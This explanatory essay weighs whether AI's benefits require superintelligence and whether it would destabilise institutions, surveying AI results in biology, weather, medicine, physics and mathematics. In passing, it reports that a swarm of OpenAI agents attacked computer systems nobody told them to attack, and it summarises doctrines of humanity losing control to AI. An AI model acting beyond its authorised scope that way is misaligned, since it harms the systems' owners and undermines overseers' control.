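# Is superintelligence needed for the benefits of AI, and would it destabilise social institutions?

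## What exactly is claimed about superintelligence, its benefits and its dangers to society?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo people at almost every sort of thinking. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers any intellect whose abilities go far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*). Nobody has yet shown a system that fits this definition, but several large companies are openly trying to build one, and people disagree sharply about whether they should.

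Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether the things people most want from AI, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth, depend on superintelligence or could come from more modest systems. The second is whether superintelligence would destabilise the economy, government and the other arrangements that let large numbers of people live together. Authors use some of the words in these questions differently, so the definitions need care.

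### The kinds of AI in dispute

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or domain, in which it may be far better than any person. The classic example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Erler and Müller point out that Bostrom was willing to call such machines "domain-specific" superintelligences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "superintelligence" more strictly. It excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because the program is superhuman in only one domain.

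Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human can. There is no agreed example, partly because the companies that build AI define the term differently. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare three of these definitions. OpenAI's requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google's requires it to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes AGI as the point where AI can match people at all tasks. None of the three definitions specifies which humans to compare with. Fletcher and Khan also describe a more concrete test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI does a job well enough that an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI.

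The terms "tool" and "agent" describe how an AI system works with people, whatever its level of ability. An agent pursues a goal through many steps of its own, with little human direction. For example, a coding agent might spend days translating a large program from one programming language to another. Tool AI, which may be narrow or fairly general, leaves the direction and the key decisions to people. For example, a diagnostic tool might suggest diagnoses to a doctor, who then decides. The same underlying model can often be used as either a tool or an agent, and this includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

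Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them at virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Physics and computation would still limit it, as they limit any system, so it might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

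### Three ways a benefit can need superintelligence

Someone who says that a benefit "needs" superintelligence may mean that there is no other way to get it, that other ways are slower, or that other ways yield less of it. For a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, the first claim is that human scientists with ordinary AI tools will never understand the disease well enough to treat it. The second is that they will find a treatment decades later than a superintelligence would, and people who fall ill in between will go without it. The third is that they will find a drug that delays the disease by a few years, whereas a superintelligence would find one that stops it. Each claim requires different evidence, and only the first implies that giving up superintelligence would mean losing the whole benefit permanently.

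Prominent authors on both sides argue mostly about timing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" without superintelligence. He concedes that it may not yield everything and that curing all diseases will take longer, a delay he calls a real cost. If some great benefit turns out to require more powerful systems, he says, humanity can build them later, once it can guarantee their safety. He adds that almost everyone would still be there to enjoy the result. People who are seriously ill now are the obvious exception.

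Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues the other side in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. His example concerns only how soon a cure arrives, since this one came without superintelligence and faster science would have brought it sooner. Aguirre and Amodei could therefore agree on nearly all the facts about medicine and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking to get cures a few years earlier.

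### Three ways an institution can lose its footing

A social institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations, such as courts, elections, markets, universities or the press. "Destabilise" can mean that an institution comes under strain and performs its function badly, like a court that receives ten times as many filings because AI has made them easy to write. It can also mean that something else replaces the institution, as if people took their disputes to a company-run AI arbitrator. Or it can mean that the institution stays in place but loses its power, as if judges still signed rulings but AI systems made the decisions and no judge could check them. More staff and better rules may relieve a strained court, but a court that has lost its power is harder to repair because it looks normal from outside.

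*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks without ending the current economic or political order. Many of them still foresee unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass deception, so they mainly predict strain on institutions. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first state or company to build superintelligence overpowers the rest and imposes its own order, supplanting existing governments. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligent systems altogether. This could happen gradually, as people hand over economic, political and social functions until the institutions they nominally run have no power left.

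Aguirre writes that AI has already worsened public discussion by filling information channels with generated content, and he expects superintelligence to concentrate power in companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the AI that is coming. He pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists what a national security adviser should fear from it: the AI could be hostile, terrorists or would-be dictators could misuse an obedient one, it could cause mass unemployment, and even peaceful inventions could be radically destabilising if too many came at once.

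### Two questions, four positions

Deciding whether superintelligence is needed for the benefits of AI does not settle whether it would destabilise society. Whether human scientists can find a cure for Alzheimer's on their own depends on the biology of the brain and on how research works, while the ability of courts and elections to withstand superintelligence depends on how fast it arrives, who controls it and how well those institutions adapt. All four combinations of answers are consistent, and the table gives an example of someone who holds each, though some examples fit better than others.

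| | Superintelligence would destabilise society | Society would cope |
|---|---|---|
| The largest benefits need it | Amodei: giving up the technology forfeits great benefits, and building it too fast is reckless | Andreessen: slowing AI costs lives, and the fears for society are a moral panic |
| AI short of it can supply most benefits | Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human: tools can do almost everything we want, and superintelligence would take power away from people | Narayanan and Kapoor, as Genewein and colleagues describe them: AI may be a "normal technology" to which societies can adapt |

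Aguirre fits his place best because he argues for both halves explicitly. Amodei needs a qualification because he writes about "powerful AI" and avoids the word superintelligence. He defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which could run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. One copy might fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but all of them together would probably meet it. They would also far outnumber the experts Genewein and colleagues use for comparison. Amodei clearly expects very large gains, and had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate how radical the benefits could be.

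The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general technologies. As Genewein and colleagues summarise the idea, AI would have profound effects, but these would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a single scale of intelligence is a useful guide, and think the power people give a system matters more. On this view, neither hopes for superintelligence nor fears of it are a good basis for planning.

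The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the least clear example of someone who believes that superintelligence is indispensable and that society will adapt to it easily, because his essays support only part of that view. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and in another essay that year he dismissed the main fears about its effects on society. But he was defending AI in general and did not say how capable a system each benefit would require.

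Which policy someone favours depends on their answers about both benefits and dangers. Anyone who shares both of Aguirre's answers has a simple case for stopping short of superintelligence, because stopping gives up little benefit and avoids great danger. Anyone who shares Amodei's has to weigh a large gain against a large danger, and will tend to argue about speed and safeguards. Anyone who shares Andreessen's has a reason to move quickly.

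### An uneven kind of intelligence

At the end of 2026 the strongest general models can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but they still get some questions wrong that most people would find easy. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with an internal version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified it within a day using Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Four days later a Google team published an exam on which the best models still make mistakes. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

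*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 544 questions in families of four, each made up of close variants of one simple task. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only about an 89% chance of getting four independent tries all right (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on these than on text.

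The exam's scores exaggerate how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because the team deliberately kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months. Still, the results show that systems that can do research mathematics continue to fail in this way. Users notice something similar. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The blogger considers the model very high in intelligence but very low in wisdom, and says it often fails to work out what its user wanted.

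This unevenness makes it hard to say where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, which a model that miscounts mugs does not have. But people's hopes and fears about superintelligence don't depend on such trivial tasks. A system could fail the definition on them for years while far exceeding people in the few fields that matter most for curing a disease or keeping a bank's computers secure.

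A more precise measurement would not remove the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure devised by two of their number, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a system by its average performance over all tasks a computer could in principle pose. The score of a system π is the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where V is how well the system does at the task and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly, but it is conceptually useful because it presents intelligence as a continuum, with no natural point at which superintelligence starts. The human standard also shifts, because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one, so Genewein and colleagues give their imaginary experts only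 the technology of 2010.

Companies may also have reasons to prefer one threshold for AGI over another. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. That threshold has legal and financial consequences for both firms but little connection to what a system can do.

Whether a benefit requires superintelligence depends partly on where the line between advanced AI and superintelligence is drawn. If the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof counts as advanced AI, the proof is evidence that great discoveries do not require superintelligence, but if that version counts as an early superintelligence, the proof is evidence for the opposite. Aguirre partly avoids this problem because he does not draw his line by intelligence alone. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability,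 and allow many that have one or two of these. That rules out full AGI as well as superintelligence, so his proposal gives up more than a ban on superintelligence alone would. A claim that some benefit does or does not need superintelligence is therefore only worth testing if it specifies the benefit and the kind of system.

### From the tool AI debate to Congress

The idea that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a tool is older than today's models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research group worried about superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. He thought an extremely capable AI could work in the same way and would be much safer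 than one that acted on its own.

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, while the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, did not. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

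Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in September 2026. AI had begun to speed up the research that produces more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei proposed that companies slow, but not halt, the growth of their models' abilities and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

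Others thought the plan far too timid. In a later essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. By then the dispute had also reached the US Congress, where members were proposing rival bills to regulate frontier models.

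## What have AI systems short of superintelligence already delivered?

Nearly everyone would agree that what AI has delivered up to December 2026 came from systems short of superintelligence, so people can get at least this much without it. Some of the results come from narrow systems, which predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, help to read mammograms and design drugs, and drive taxis. Others come from general frontier models, which in 2026 began to design proteins, do research calculations in physics and prove famous conjectures. The results from narrow systems show how far AI can go without being general, while those from frontier models bear on what people would give up if they kept only narrow AI.

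### Results from narrow systems

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Biologists want the shape because it largely determines what the protein does, and finding it by experiment can take years. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions for free, and its developers say their accuracy is regularly competitive with experiment. By late 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*.

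Many proteins work by attaching to one another, so researchers also use AlphaFold to predict how they fit together. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues ran it on the proteins of 2,812 viruses and obtained 8,028 high-confidence structures of protein pairs. They grouped the contact surfaces by similarity into 1,598 types, of which 471 (29.5%) resembled nothing that experimenters had recorded. The new structures include surface proteins that matter for vaccines and viral enzymes that antiviral drugs aim to block.

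However, "high-confidence" is AlphaFold's own rating. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada biyoloji devrimi* reports that laboratory tests on a herpes virus confirmed only 30 of 83 protein complexes with that rating. Predictions about pairs and larger groups of proteins are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

Weather forecasting has changed in a similar way. Forecasters traditionally use supercomputers to solve the equations of physics, whereas AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over time. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. It needed about eight minutes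 on one chip to produce a 15-day forecast.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. AI weather models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that conventional systems produce from satellite and weather station data, so AI has replaced only part of the conventional forecasting process.

In medicine, the best evidence is probably a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, because it assigned about 106,000 women at random. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the rest, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with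 AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is less clear about whether patients end up healthier. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

A drug that AI helped to discover has now reached the last stage of testing before approval. Insilico Medicine used AI models to choose a protein to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. In a trial reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety,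 but the team also measured how much air patients could breathe out. On average, this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the kind regulators usually want before approving a drug, received a dose on 9 September 2026. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, with much of that time spent treating and observing patients.

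Waymo's driverless taxis are also narrow, since they only drive, but they are not tool AI, because no person makes the decisions on the road. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo produced these figures itself and decided what counted as comparable. Still, an 82% reduction means that the human rate is more than five times as high, so only a very large error could erase the gap.

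Injury crashes also don't measure everything that matters about a driver. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, though the company says nobody was hurt.

### What the narrow systems show

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre notes that many of the most capable AI systems are narrow and already superhuman at their particular tasks. He would speed up medicine by giving such tools to biologists, chemists and medical researchers. He sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because the world already has millions of people whose genius AI can help bring out.

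Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, go further and propose building AI almost entirely out of specialists. Each would be a small model trained on carefully chosen material from one field and on an explicit map of that field's concepts, such as a database of how drugs, genes and diseases are related. A small general model would divide the work among them. To evaluate a new drug, for example, it would send the chemistry to one specialist and the legal questions to another, then combine their answers. They call the specialists "domain-specific superintelligence" and argue that a large enough collection of them would make a single general model redundant. Nobody has yet built such a collection that matches the frontier models.

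These results show that AI can far exceed people at a valuable task without being able to do much else. They are weaker evidence that most of AI's benefits can come from such narrow systems. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and GenCast learned from about 40 years of weather records. Both had a clear measure of success, as does a program that looks for tumours. A researcher who wants to know why some people's memories fail in old age has no comparable set of right answers to train a system on, and may not know which task to automate.

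### Results from general frontier models

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models helped design. Designing a protein is roughly AlphaFold's problem in reverse. The designer starts with a job, such as blocking a signal that helps cancer cells evade the immune system, and looks for a shape that would do it and a sequence that would fold into that shape. Scientists already use specialised programs for this, but each accepts only certain kinds of input. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a general model can switch from one design task to another when the user changes the written instructions.

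The main experiment involved minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, and the model wrote code that generated shapes to fit them. A specialised program then proposed sequences for those shapes, and other specialised programs helped pick the most promising candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of these in the laboratory and that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. All five targets had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. An earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher rates, but the two are hard to compare because the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter their designs before testing and on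 what they count as binding.

GPT-6.2 often did better when it started from a protein that already worked. When OpenAI asked it to redesign the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. Its new sequences for known minibinders succeeded in 75 of 88 cases for one target but only 8 of 59 for another.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI's main evidence against this comes from three entirely new shapes, for which 14 of 107 proteins bound. For one of these shapes the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

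None of these proteins is a medicine yet. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. Researchers would still have to find out how stable and selective each protein is.

The protein work also depended on narrow AI. GPT-6.2 supplied the shapes in the main experiment, while specialised programs supplied the sequences and did much of the selection. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says that specialised systems are still needed for key stages. Computer tests of separate steps gave mixed results. The table combines figures from Infobae and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The general model is GPT-6.2 for placing small molecules and an internal OpenAI model for the other tasks.

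| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% of designs succeeded | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Work out where a small molecule sits in a protein | about 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predict a whole protein's shape from its sequence (1 = perfect match) | 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

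The general model is far behind on the last task, the one that made AlphaFold famous. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to stay ahead on most individual tasks, Kasanmascheff reports. But general models are improving at tasks they weren't built for. In early November Xinming Tu, a researcher at Phylo, tested several on predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models did better than specialised models trained on large collections of protein sequences, according to UA.News.

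The evidence from physics covers many more topics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. As far as the team knew, none of the answers was publicly available. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. One problem, for example, is to find a quantity from black hole theory in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. To solve the problem, a physicist has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that can handle the points where the equations break down. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

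The team gave the problems to five AI agents without hints. The agents could search the web and run programs, and only their final answers counted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for less than $3 per problem on average. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and two models that anyone can download got 27 and 21. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 without web search, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature. The team initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Each agent attempted the full set only once, so a second run might give slightly different scores.

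These problems call for known methods and great care but little originality, and physicists still have to decide what is worth calculating. Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working on its own. In their experience, agents asked for new research problems suggest details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at dropping a question that has proved too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting, which good researchers do often.

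General models have gone well beyond routine work in mathematics. Waves can pile up into a very high peak at a single moment, as light does at the focus of a lens. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says, roughly, that such extreme focusing cannot last long. Mathematicians proved it for two dimensions in 2019. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI's models finished a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and it passed a computer check in Lean the next day.

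The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that the proof also settled two other well-known problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room an infinitely thin needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had settled it only up to three dimensions.

It is less clear how much people have learned from such proofs. OpenAI published this one so that researchers could work out their own explanations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Three days later, mathematicians at a meeting in London complained that AI laboratories were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). They had already spent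 weeks on OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Other researchers, led by Anders Hansen, then found that the version checked in Lean did not match the written paper, although Hansen believes the checked version does solve the problem.

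The practical benefits are even further off. In October, OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The result may help people find faster methods in fields such as computational biology, but OpenAI says this "will require significant further research".

### What the general models show

People who think the largest benefits need superintelligence can point out that one line of general models produced all of these results. As OpenAI's models improved overall, they became useful in one science after another, without OpenAI building separate systems for waves and proteins.

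Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measures models by log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to get solutions to open mathematics problems it had been posing to its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7. He also says the measure does not translate directly into particular tasks, so the expected gains could be in fields that have little to do with curing diseases.

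Companies are also moving their scientists towards general models. By July 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, and several of its scientists had joined projects based on the general model Gemini, in fields such as genomics and nuclear fusion. "Our strategy has evolved", said Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice-president of research, as quoted (in French) in KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini* (2026). The move shows what a leading company expects to work best. But a company may also prefer general models because it can sell them to more customers, so its choice is weaker evidence of what narrow systems could have achieved with the same money and talent.

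### "No superintelligence" and "narrow AI only"

Stopping short of superintelligence could mean allowing general models up to some limit, or allowing only narrow AI. A limit at the level of today's frontier models would preserve every result described so far. A narrow-only policy would preserve AlphaFold, the weather forecasts, the mammography system, rentosertib and Waymo's taxis, but would take away the models that solved the physics problems and proved the local smoothing conjecture, as well as the everyday uses of chatbots and coding agents. Showing that people can do without superintelligence therefore does not show that they can do without general AI, though AlphaFold's success is often used to argue for both.

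The benefits lost under a narrow-only policy would depend on whether specialised systems could replace general ones. In protein science they mostly could, judging by the table, although researchers would lose the convenience of describing what they want in ordinary language. Mathematics is harder to judge. Belova and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a geometry-only system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A much stronger specialised system might also have found the local smoothing proof, but nobody has run that comparison. The loss looks greatest in theoretical physics, because the 50 problems came from so many specialties that a narrow approach would need a separate system for nearly every one of them.

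Banning only superintelligence gives up fewer benefits than allowing only narrow AI, but it leaves more of the danger in place. The models that help physicists also help AI companies build stronger models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks its agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46%, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People remained central to the work. But if today's frontier models stayed available, anyone who wanted to break the ban would start with some of the best tools for building superintelligence. This is the strongest reason to consider allowing only narrow AI, even though that gives up more benefits.

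Aguirre's proposal lies between the two. He would permit general systems "at human but not superhuman level", as well as general systems that answer questions without acting on their own. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra, which did best on the physics problems, would qualify. Chandra and colleagues think some frontier models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations, and the agents in their test worked without human help. If that makes GPT-6 Astra too capable, too general and too autonomous at once, Aguirre's rule would exclude it. A version that did the same calculations under a physicist's direction might still be allowed, and might be nearly as useful.

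### What nobody has measured

Very few of these results are measured in lives, health or income. AlphaFold's developers count users and predictions, forecasters measure the accuracy of their forecasts, and OpenAI counts proteins that bind to a target. Each could lead to large benefits, but only after several more steps. For example, an accurate storm forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people and they have somewhere to go.

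Waymo's figures come closest to measuring a health benefit, because they concern injuries avoided. But the 270 million miles they cover are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, so the effect on total US road injuries is still tiny. The benefit would be very large if the same rate held everywhere, including in places with snow or bad roads where the cars have driven little. The rentosertib figures so far come from a few dozen patients over three months.

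This record is thin partly because the results from general models are only weeks or months old, and even a very useful discovery takes longer than that to show up in health statistics. The lack of measured gains is therefore equally poor evidence that today's AI will deliver little and that people need something stronger. Nobody has yet seen what existing systems will achieve once hospitals, laboratories and companies have had ten years to use them.

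What a superintelligent system would add also cannot be tested yet, because no such system exists. Existing exams are not an adequate substitute. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, so a superintelligence could score only one point higher, however much better it was at physics. The gap between the weaker and stronger agents, from 21 correct answers to 49, shows that better general models can do more of the work that experts already know how to do, but it provides little evidence about problems that experts cannot solve.

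Open problems in mathematics are the best available substitute because people have tried and failed to solve them for decades. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can add something to mathematics that human effort had not. But mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check a proof within hours or days, so researchers learn almost at once whether a new idea works. Nobody can check a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that way, so even a superintelligence that proposed one would have to wait for results from patients.

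## Which benefits are held back by a lack of intelligence, and which by something else?

Waiting for results from patients is one of several delays that greater intelligence does not directly remove. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known attempt to work out how much such limits matter. He assumes that companies build powerful AI and asks what it could achieve in the following five to ten years.

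### Marginal returns to intelligence

The extra output from one more worker or machine, which economists call its marginal return, depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

He lists five things that can slow progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Some work has to wait for slow processes, since cells take days to grow and some studies of people take decades. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody could predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and government decisions can also get in the way, and he thinks they have held back nuclear power and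 supersonic flight. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs.

Genewein and colleagues give a similar list for superintelligence and add the limits of logic, since no method can answer every mathematical question. They warn that it is hard to tell from such a list whether a particular feat is possible.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI that lacks data could help build the instrument that collects it, and one that has to wait for animal experiments could develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. He therefore rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

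His most detailed forecast concerns biology. He imagines AI doing nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. By his estimate, roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new methods, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, so that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts it could make a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

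The forecast depends on his claim that a shortage of talent holds back these discoveries. He argues that a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and that many could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Successful researchers attract money and gifted students, which makes further success more likely whatever their talent. And some of those 25 years were spent waiting for data, because biologists worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria partly by comparing it with viral genomes, and enough of those had to be sequenced first.

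In 2024 Amodei wrote that his predictions for biology might come true in seven to twelve years if powerful AI arrived early, which means between 2031 and 2036. His September 2026 forecast of cures within five to ten years gives the same dates. However, he originally counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, so the newer forecast makes sense only if he thinks powerful AI has arrived or very nearly has.

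### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits the whole however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers use a simple formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the steps that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI speeds up only discovery, p is 4/12, or one third. Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process to 8.4 years, a speed-up of about 1.4. Making discovery instant still leaves eight years, so the speed-up is only 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

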